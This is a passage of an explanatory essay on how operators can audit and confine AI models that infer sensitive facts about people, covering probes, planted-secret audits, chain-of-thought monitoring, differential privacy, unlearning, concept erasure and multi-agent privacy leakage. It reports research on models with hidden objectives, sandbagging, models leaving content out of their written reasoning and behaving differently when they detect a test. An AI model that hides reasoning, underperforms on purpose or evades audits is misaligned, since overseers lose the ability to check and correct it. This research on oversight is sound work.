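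Someone still has to notice the pattern, possibly among thousands of directions. A direction may also respond to the clues even if the model hasn't inferred the sensitive fact. As with probes, the retailer should therefore check a promising direction against labelled customers and an untrained network.

Other tools use a language model trained to take another model's internal representations as input and answer questions about them. The operator can ask an open question, such as what a representation reveals about the customer. But the language model knows a lot about the world, so if the representation contains only a list of purchases, it may work out the pregnancy itself and report it as something the stock model had inferred. Its answers are therefore more useful for deciding what to probe for than as evidence about that model.

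A third approach is to look for what makes one model different from others. *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models* (2026) builds a shared dictionary, or atlas, from a panel of reference models and subtracts what the atlas can explain from the audited model's representation:

r = h − Dz

A second sparse autoencoder then searches the remainder r. To test this, the researchers planted three objectives in versions of two language models, Mistral and Qwen: promoting an invented dessert called Lunaria Mousse, arguing for Ptolemy's ancient account of how the planets move, and slipping in praise for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. The directions they found were on average between 5.2 and 21.8 times as active in text showing the planted behaviour as in control text. Suppressing these directions strongly enough stopped the behaviour completely, but suppressing them only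 while the model read the prompt had no effect.

These secrets were easy to find because the planted behaviour appeared openly in the text the researchers analysed. Anyone who read the transcripts would have noticed the dessert. The method also depends on the secret being unusual. If every model in the panel infers a user's gender from a chat, the atlas will account for that inference and the remainder won't contain it.

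### Audits with planted secrets

A blind audit is a fairer test because the auditors don't know what someone has planted in the model. In an exercise Anthropic published in 2025, four teams examined a language model that the company had trained to pursue a hidden objective. Three teams found the objective, but the fourth, which could only converse with the model and had no access to its weights or training data, did not. All four teams studied the same altered model, so the exercise doesn't measure how often auditors would report a hidden objective in a model that had none.

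Operators can measure how often a detection method raises false alarms only if they also test it on unaltered models. In December 2025, AISI published an auditing game that tested ten ways of detecting sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs worse than it can. Its auditors could not reliably tell the sandbagging models from the ordinary ones. Sandbagging is different from an unrequested inference, but the result is a reason not to rely on a method that has been tested only on models with something to find.

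Jordan Taylor, a researcher at AISI, gave a more optimistic personal view in 2026. Taylor thinks auditors can usually find a planted goal if the model is aware of it, for example by examining the model's internals or by writing the beginning of its reply and letting it continue. But Taylor suspects that today's models may be an easy case. *Loss of Oversight*, the May 2026 report by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, draws on 25 expert interviews to assess how models may become harder to audit, monitor and investigate.

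The main weakness of this evidence for unrequested inferences is probably that a language model trained to keep a secret may be aware of it, and able to state it if an auditor finds the right way to ask. A stock model can't put what it has learned into words. Even a language model may use a fact it can't describe, as GPT-3.5 did with some of its hidden functions. Success at finding planted secrets may therefore overstate how well an audit would find an inference that arose by accident.

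### Reading the written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this is the easiest place to look. If a shopping assistant writes "this customer is probably pregnant" before recommending vitamins, the operator can read the inference without using a probe. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, recommend monitoring such reasoning alongside other methods, but warn that monitoring misses some misbehaviour and could become less useful as developers change how they build models.

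An operator can't assume that a model used every thought it wrote down. *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) measured how much each written step affected the final answer. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, steps after the fifth of six had little or no helpful effect. On bracket-matching and formal logic tests, this drop-off usually came in the last 30% of the reasoning. If a customer's pregnancy comes up only in the last lines of the reasoning, the model may already have settled on its answer.

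A more serious obstacle is that the model may make the inference without writing it down. Researchers measure how much models can do this way by giving them tasks to answer without any written steps, and they rate each task's difficulty by how long a person would need. A June 2026 study estimated that leading models could complete tasks that take people over three minutes, and that this length was doubling about every 373 days.

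AISI has since found a much larger jump. According to 凤凰网, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written working, maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The earlier models that AISI tested had reached at most about six minutes. At one doubling every 373 days, an increase from six minutes to 40 would take nearly three years. The 40 minutes and the three minutes aren't directly comparable, because the studies used different problems and timed them against different people. Still, an operator shouldn't plan on the slower trend continuing.

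The minutes measure how hard the problem is for a person, and the model may take only a moment. They also come largely from problems that need many sequential steps, whereas inferring something about a person often depends more on knowledge. Someone who knows about Melbourne's hook turns needs seconds to work out where the Reddit user lives. Monitoring written reasoning could never rule out inferences that short.

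Even a long list of clues may take few steps to combine. In logarithms, Bayes' rule becomes a sum:

log(new odds) = log(old odds) + log(LR₁) + log(LR₂) + … + log(LRₙ)

Here each LR is the likelihood ratio of one independent clue. A neural network layer computes weighted sums, so once the model has recognised ten clues, a single layer can add them together. A person might need half an hour to do the same with pen and paper. Measuring a model's ability in human minutes may therefore seriously understate how much it can infer about someone without writing anything.

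Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* measures how much hidden sequential computation a model's design permits. Opaque serial depth is the longest chain of computation that doesn't pass through something people can read, such as a written word. In a standard language model, the number of layers limits this chain, so a longer calculation has to go through the written text. If developers let a model pass internal numbers from one step to the next instead, the chain can grow with every step. An operator can use this measure to estimate how much sequential thinking could be hidden, but not whether the model does any. It is also of little use for studying how a model adds up clues, because that needs hardly any depth.

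In AISI's tests, recent models were also better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when instructed to, though they struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. The tests don't show how often models leave things out without being told to.

OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) examined what affects a model's ability to reason without writing and its ability to control what it writes. Models that predict text better before any further training tend to reason better without writing, as do models with certain design changes. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful answers, can increase its control over what it writes. OpenAI calls both abilities imperfect measures of how easy a model is to monitor, but expects models to become harder to monitor through their written reasoning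 as they become more capable. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) that many of the properties that make monitoring possible are already weakening, some faster than they had expected.

Written reasoning is still worth reading because it can reveal inferences that no list of attributes would have suggested. The operator learns much less from reasoning that contains nothing suspicious, especially about inferences that a well-informed person could make quickly.

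### What a negative result allows an operator to say

Suppose the retailer checks a random sample of 1,000 of its shopping assistant's answers and none mentions a customer's pregnancy. The true rate is then probably below about 0.3%, since a higher rate would produce at least one mention in such a sample more than 95% of the time. A rate of 0.3% would still mean 3,000 mentions in a million answers. The sample should come from ordinary use, because this limit may not hold if the assistant can detect an audit.

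An operator that uses probes or internal searches needs to know how often they miss an inference the model has made. It can measure this by deliberately training models to make the inference. The retailer could train 20 copies of its stock model to predict pregnancy as well as sales, some strongly and some only slightly, and another 20 to ignore pregnancy, then run the full set of tests on all 40. If the tests detected the pregnancy inference in 18 of the first group and one of the second, they would have a miss rate of 10% and a false alarm rate of 5%.

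If the retailer had thought there was a 30% chance that its real model represented pregnancy, a negative result would bring this down to

(0.3 × 0.1) / (0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.95) ≈ 4%

If accidental inferences are harder to find than planted ones, and the tests would catch only half of them, the probability falls only to 18%. The retailer can't directly measure how much harder they are to find, so it should report its assumption along with the result.

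The retailer could then fairly say that linear probes and small neural networks, tested on 5,000 customers not used to train them, recovered no more about pregnancy from the model's last layer than from the raw purchases. It could add that the same tests had detected 18 of 20 planted cases. It could not say that the model reveals nothing about pregnancy, because the raw purchases may reveal a lot and the last layer may preserve that information. It could draw conclusions about depression, debt or job loss only if it had tested for them. It would have to repeat the tests after retraining the model or adding a new data source.

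## Can a model be confined to its task?

If the retailer finds that its stock model has inferred pregnancy, it can restrict the data that the model receives or learns from, remove information from the model's weights or representations, or restrict its answers. If several systems share the work, the retailer can also restrict the information that passes between them. Each of these limits prevents some inferences, but research on databases explains why none can guarantee that a useful model reveals nothing about anyone.

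### A promise that no useful database can keep

In 1977 the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn anything about a person that they couldn't learn without it. In *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, Dwork and Naor (2010) proved that a useful database can't meet this goal in general. Suppose someone knows only that the radio host Terry Gross is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. A database of women's average heights by nationality would let them work out Gross's exact height, even if it contains no record of her.

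The proof generalizes this example. Suppose the secret is the digit 7, and someone who knows the database's contents can tell that its answer to a certain question will end in 5. They add the two digits and publish only the last digit of the total, which is 2. A reader who doesn't know the database's answer learns nothing from the 2, because the secret could still be any digit, but a reader who has the answer can work out that the total was 12 and the secret is 7. The proof also covers databases that add random errors to their answers, as long as the answers stay roughly right. The only sure defence is a database whose answers give nobody any information.

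Dwork and Naor concede that the adversary in their proof is arguably contrived, since few people publish clues designed to fit a particular database. But a language model has a huge amount of outside knowledge, and some of it will happen to fit whatever data the model receives. GPT-4 could locate the Reddit user who complained about a hook turn only because it had already learned about Melbourne's traffic rules.

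### What differential privacy guarantees

Dwork and colleagues proposed a different goal, which is to limit how much a person risks by being in the data. Let K be a program that uses some randomness to compute an answer from a dataset. Let D and D′ be any two datasets that are identical except that one contains one extra person's record. K is ε-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible answers,

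Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D′) ∈ S]

If ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105. Suppose an insurer consults the answer before deciding whether to cover a woman, and the chance of refusal would be 10% if her record were not in the data. With her record included, the chance is at most about 11%, whatever else the insurer knows.

In *The Promise of Differential Privacy*, Dwork (2011) describes a harm that differential privacy doesn't prevent. Mary smokes, a study finds that smoking causes cancer, and her insurer raises her premiums. The insurer would have raised them even if she had stayed out of the study, because the harm comes from the finding, not from her record. Differential privacy deliberately preserves such findings, since they are the reason for doing the study. Mary may even benefit if the finding persuades her to stop smoking.

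The stock model has the same problem. Differential privacy is a good remedy for memorisation but does little about inference. If the retailer trained the model with it, nobody could learn much from the model about whether a particular customer's purchases were in the training data. But the model could still learn that prenatal vitamins predict nappy sales, and apply that pattern to every new customer.

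The guarantee also weakens as records and analyses accumulate. For a group of c people, the factor e^ε becomes e^(cε). Ten analyses of the same data, each with an ε of 0.1, can have a combined factor of e¹, or about 2.72, which would raise the limit on the insurer's chance of refusal from 11% to 27%. If a developer had protected each of the 5,045 training documents about City 50337 separately with the same ε, the factor for all of them would be e^504.5, which is too large to impose any limit, so the model could still learn that the city was Paris. For the same reason, the retailer would have to protect all of a customer's purchases as one record instead of protecting each receipt separately.

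Differential privacy usually reduces accuracy, because the randomness that hides one person's record also obscures real patterns. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), a survey of privacy risks in language models, reports that fine-tuning with differential privacy on sensitive subjects may make a model less useful at reasonable values of ε.

### Withholding the input

A model can't get more information about a customer from its input than the input contains. If the retailer adds up each shop's purchases before they reach the model, no probe can recover which customer is pregnant from the model's representations. This is the strongest limit available to the retailer, and the retailer doesn't need to list sensitive attributes to use it. However, the model can no longer use patterns that appear only in individual histories, such as how long vitamin buyers wait before they buy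 nappies. Adding up purchases also fails to protect customers when a group is very small, because the total for a shop with one loyalty-card customer is that customer's shopping.

Deleting only the sensitive column gives much weaker protection. Song and Shmatikov's probe could still predict patients' ages better than chance after ages were removed from the health records, because other columns contained some of the same information.

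### Filtering training data and unlearning

A developer can also try to keep a general model from learning the facts that an inference requires. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch after filtering out biology text that could help someone build a weapon. The filtered models resisted relearning this knowledge during up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens about biological threats, and the filtering did not noticeably harm unrelated abilities. However, the models could still use the missing information when it was in the prompt, so a filtered model with web search could look it up.

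Unlearning, which is meant to remove a fact from a finished model, takes far less compute than training a new model on filtered data, but it also seems easier to undo. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) made models unlearn a set of facts and then retrained them on some of those facts. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on the remaining facts, which could not be guessed from the facts used in retraining. The unlearning had apparently hidden most of the facts without removing them. Newer methods may do better, but an operator should test a model with this kind of retraining before assuming the facts are gone.

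Both approaches suit a compact subject that few users need, but inferences about people mostly depend on common knowledge. To stop a transport company's chatbot from inferring that a user is in Melbourne, a developer would have to remove its knowledge of Melbourne's traffic rules, which it needs for its job. Filtering can also miss documents that imply a fact without stating it. For a narrow job, training a small model for that job alone may be more practical. The gender network contains no information about hook turns, although a probe could still recover race from its representations.

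### Erasing an attribute from the representation

An operator that can name the attribute can try to erase it from the model's representations. Adversarial censoring, which trains the model against an opponent that tries to predict the attribute, often left information that a new probe could find. *LEACE* (2023) introduced least-squares concept erasure, which makes the average representation the same for every value of the attribute. If the average is the same for pregnant customers and everyone else, for example, it is proven that no linear probe can predict pregnancy better than a constant guess.

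A linear probe computes a score b + w·x from a representation x, so if two groups have the same average x, they also have the same average score. The usual penalties for training a classifier are convex, which means that the average penalty for several scores is never lower than the penalty for their average. Replacing every score with the common average therefore can't increase the total penalty, so the probe does no better than a constant guess. Conversely, if no linear probe can beat a constant guess on any such penalty, the averages must be equal.

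LEACE makes the averages equal with the formula

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

where μ is the average representation. W rescales the representations so that they vary equally in every direction, P keeps only the directions along which the groups' averages differ, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. Subtracting the result removes those differences. Many transformations would do this, but LEACE changes the representations less, on average, than any other linear one. With only two groups, it removes a single direction.

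A nonlinear probe may still succeed. In the earlier example, shoppers with a certain condition buy exactly one of two products, while everyone else buys both or neither. On average, each group buys each product half the time. This already meets LEACE's requirement, so LEACE would change nothing, but a nonlinear probe could identify every shopper with the condition. The guarantee also applies only to the data used to fit the eraser. On new customers, small differences between the groups' averages can remain, especially if the representation is large and the sample small.

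Researchers have tried to make erasure work against nonlinear probes. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) found that stronger erasure made the representations less useful on every dataset it tested, and that beyond a certain point it did a lot of damage for little extra protection. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, erased attributes gradually to track this loss of usefulness. The loss was smaller for more capable models, whose representations keep attributes better separated. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) notes that earlier nonlinear methods lacked formal guarantees. It offers one, but the guarantee depends on perfect conditions, including exact reconstruction of the original representation once the attribute is added back.

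### When the attribute and the task go together

Erasure has a more basic drawback when the attribute is correlated with the task. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, studied 19,237 chest X-rays from a New Zealand hospital. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the attribute to hide was a chest tube, which reveals that the patient has had invasive treatment. A collapsed lung appeared in 1,253 of the 1,423 images with a tube (88%) and 1,943 of the 17,814 without one (11%).

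Suppose a program diagnosed every image correctly. It would report a collapsed lung in 88% of the images with tubes and 11% of the others, so its answers alone would reveal a lot about who had a tube. To reveal nothing, it would have to report a collapsed lung equally often in both groups. It would make the fewest errors by lowering the rate among images with tubes to 11%. Overall accuracy would fall only to 94.3%, but the program would miss about 1,098 of the 1,253 collapsed lungs in the images with tubes, which show patients already being treated.

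LEACE is less strict than this because it equalises only average linear scores. But in the simplest case, where erasure leaves the gap between sick and healthy patients unchanged within each group, the gap between a sick patient with a tube and a healthy patient without one shrinks to 23% of its former size. Because patients' scores vary, a linear classifier will then confuse these two kinds of patient more often.

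Erasing the attribute across the whole population can also leave it detectable within subgroups. After LEACE, an attacker working from the representations alone did worse at finding chest tubes across all patients than someone who knew only the diagnosis, but could still tell who had a tube among patients with the same diagnosis. He and colleagues prove that when the task and the attribute are correlated, no representation with a useful linear signal for the task can pass both the population-wide test and the within-diagnosis test. They propose removing only the differences between patients with the same diagnosis. This recovered most of the accuracy that linear classifiers had lost to LEACE, but the representations still reveal whatever the diagnosis implies about tubes.

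Their goal is probably more sensible, since hiding the tube completely would mean withholding the diagnosis from people who need it. Their method still requires labels for both the task and the attribute, and it doesn't protect against nonlinear probes. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (2024) concluded more broadly that if the input leaves some uncertainty about the right answer, any representation useful for the task must leak information about something else.

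### Harmless answers that reveal a secret together

An operator can filter a model's answers instead of changing the model. A filter can stop any single answer from stating a sensitive fact, but it can miss compositional leakage, in which several answers together disclose a fact that none of them states. In *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) tested whether language models could prevent this. In one scenario, one agent has a table of customers' names and ID numbers, a second has purchases listed by ID, and a third has insurance claims that link products to health conditions. An attacker who questions all three can learn that John has no diagnosed heart condition but has bought a blood-pressure monitor and a cholesterol test, and can then conclude that he is worried about his heart.

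The researchers built 119 scenarios, covering both sensitive conclusions the agents should block and harmless ones they should allow. The attacker was always Qwen3-32B. The defending agents ran on one of three models, and the researchers tested several defense methods. In the simplest, each agent reasoned step by step about its own table. In another, it also estimated what the questioner already knew and wanted. In a third, it voted several times on whether to answer. In the last, the agents shared their past questions and answers and all voted, and one vote was enough to block the answer.

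The first figure in each pair below is the percentage of sensitive scenarios in which the attacker failed, and the second is the percentage of harmless scenarios in which the questioner succeeded.

| Defence | Qwen3-32B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning | 31.1 / 68.9 | 34.1 / 65.9 | 70.5 / 63.6 |
| Reasoning about the questioner's aims | 88.8 / 57.1 | 96.6 / 52.9 | 94.2 / 61.6 |
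| Repeated votes by one agent | 97.1 / 57.4 | 92.7 / 61.0 | 81.1 / 65.6 |
| Shared vote by all agents | 86.5 / 70.2 | 89.9 / 69.7 | 88.0 / 66.3 |

Step-by-step reasoning helped Qwen and Gemini even less than the table suggests. With Qwen as the defender, the attacker failed in 31.1% of sensitive scenarios, but the questioner also failed in 31.1% of harmless ones. Gemini's two failure rates were also equal, at 34.1%. The attacker may simply have made mistakes at the same rate in both kinds of scenario, so these results give no evidence that either model protected the sensitive facts. Giving the agents a list of sensitive combinations and the history of questions raised the attacker's failure rate to 39.1% for Gemini and 92.1% for GPT-5, but slightly lowered it for Qwen.

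Reasoning about the questioner's aims blocked most attacks but also many harmless requests. The shared vote blocked fewer harmless requests, but even at its best, with Gemini, it both blocked the sensitive conclusion and allowed the matching harmless one in only 61.8% of pairs.

Patil and colleagues made the tests unrealistically easy for the attacker in one way by giving it a correct plan for combining the tables, whereas a real attacker would have to work out which facts to combine. The tests were also easy for the defenders, since all the stronger methods included the list of sensitive combinations, which an operator worried about unforeseen inferences wouldn't have. The agents could also see the questioner's earlier questions, which an attacker might prevent by using several accounts. All the data were synthetic, so the percentages can't show how often such attacks would succeed in a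 real company. The shared vote adds another risk, because it brings together answers that the separate tables were meant to keep apart.

*PrivAct* (2026) later replaced the defenders in these scenarios with models trained to protect privacy, and they did better than step-by-step reasoning. But limiting each agent separately may not be enough. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) considers a chain in which every agent satisfies

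I(Oᵢ; Sᵢ) ≤ εᵢ

where Oᵢ is the agent's output, Sᵢ its own sensitive data and εᵢ the most that the one may reveal about the other. The analysis shows that the output of the whole chain can still leak much more than these limits suggest. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey, finds that controls on individual steps do less about composition than about any other kind of privacy failure.

### Leaks without an attacker's questions

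*Agent Tools Orchestration Leaks More* (2025) found that a single agent using several tools for an ordinary task sometimes combined their harmless outputs into a sensitive conclusion and included it in its reply. Instructions to protect privacy helped only a little, and further training reduced the leakage but didn't end it. The tasks were designed to be risky, so the results don't show how common the problem is in practice.

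An agent's requests can also leak private information. In *MosaicLeaks*, Gurung, Gella and colleagues (2026) gave agents 1,001 research tasks, most of which required both a company's private documents and the web. An adversary saw only the web searches. In one example, the agent searches twice for the 2020 growth in online traffic at a shop called Lee's Market, finds the answer in a private document, and then runs a search that contains the figure 15%. The adversary can infer that the shop's online traffic grew by 15% that year.

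The agent Qwen3-4B-Instruct completed 48.7% of the tasks and leaked private information in 34.0%. Telling it to avoid leaks reduced leakage only to 25.5%. Training it purely to complete tasks raised its completion rate to 59.3% but also raised leakage to 51.8%, partly because the agent searched more. This training rewarded the agent for searching the right source and for finding and choosing the document that contained the answer, and it did not penalise leaks.

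Gurung and colleagues then added a penalty based on a classifier that estimates the chance P that a set of searches leaks something. For each new batch of searches w, one part of the penalty was

max(0, P(W) − max(P(W without w), τ))

where W is the recent searches including w, and τ is a threshold of 0.5. A judge would need the same comparison to assess a mosaic claim. A second part penalised batches that leaked by themselves. The new agent completed 58.1% of tasks and leaked in 6.5%. It made more searches than the original, but named the company in 16.8% of them instead of 42.9%. Removing every name from its searches as well cut leakage to 1.1% and success to 52.6%.

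This is the most encouraging result for confinement, because the agent kept almost all its gains from training. But the classifier needed a list of the company's secrets, and the tasks covered only three companies. A stricter judge, Claude Opus 4.7, found leaks in 14.3% of sampled tasks, though it also found more leaks by the untrained agent (52.0%).

Filters can be more useful if they check who will receive the information. Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, tested one that lets a protected fact through only to agents with permission to see it. It cut unauthorised disclosure from 96.7% to 29.25% while preserving 94.1% of authorised disclosures. Redacting every protected fact cut unauthorised disclosure by about as much, to 28.3%, but preserved only 20.5% of authorised disclosures. Nearly all the remaining leaks happened because the filter failed to recognise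 protected information. It would probably do worse with a conclusion that nobody had thought to protect.

### Limiting use instead of capability

Song and Shmatikov conclude that regulators should focus on how people apply models, because it may be impossible to list everything a model has learned, let alone control it. Later evidence strengthens their case by showing that a probe can recover race even from an untrained network's representations of X-rays. A rule against learning race would therefore be hard to satisfy with any network that processes the images.

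Limits on use can also reduce accuracy by much less. The retailer could keep individual histories in its stock model but allow staff to use the representations only for forecasts. It could log every access to them and delete them after each forecast. It could also store them apart from any data that identify pregnant customers, such as a baby-club membership list, since an attacker needs labelled examples to train a probe. Misuse would still be possible, for example if nobody read the log or a new owner changed the rules.

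Rules for individual steps can also miss harm that arises from the whole sequence. In *Beyond Disclosure*, KC, Neekhra and colleagues (2026) imagine a cancer survivor whose country allows people to keep a past diagnosis from insurers. The survivor tells a chatbot that they fear the cancer will return, and later asks it to help with an insurance form. The chatbot's draft doesn't mention cancer, but it draws on the earlier conversation and refers to regular hospital visits and a career break for health reasons. The insurer's software then rates the applicant as a higher risk. KC and colleagues argue that each step could be lawful even though the steps together defeat the legal protection.

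The rule that data should be used only for the purpose they were collected for covers part of this problem. KC and colleagues want software to enforce this rule by recording the setting in which a user shared something and checking it before each new use. The chatbot could then keep the conversation about cancer out of the insurance form. But it would still need to recognise that "regular hospital visits" came from that conversation, and filters tend to miss such indirect clues.

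Limiting use is a poor substitute for limiting capability when information leaves the operator's control. A hospital that publishes representations of its X-rays can't log what other people do with them, so it has to remove what sensitive information it can before publishing. The same applies to a developer that releases a model's weights, especially if a single misuse could do irreversible harm.

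A rule for staff also does little when the model itself acts on an inference. If a chat model gives worse answers to people who seem less educated, no employee has misused anything, and an access log would look normal. To detect this, the operator would have to compare the model's answers to different users. That comparison is harder when the model infers that it is being tested, since it may then behave differently.
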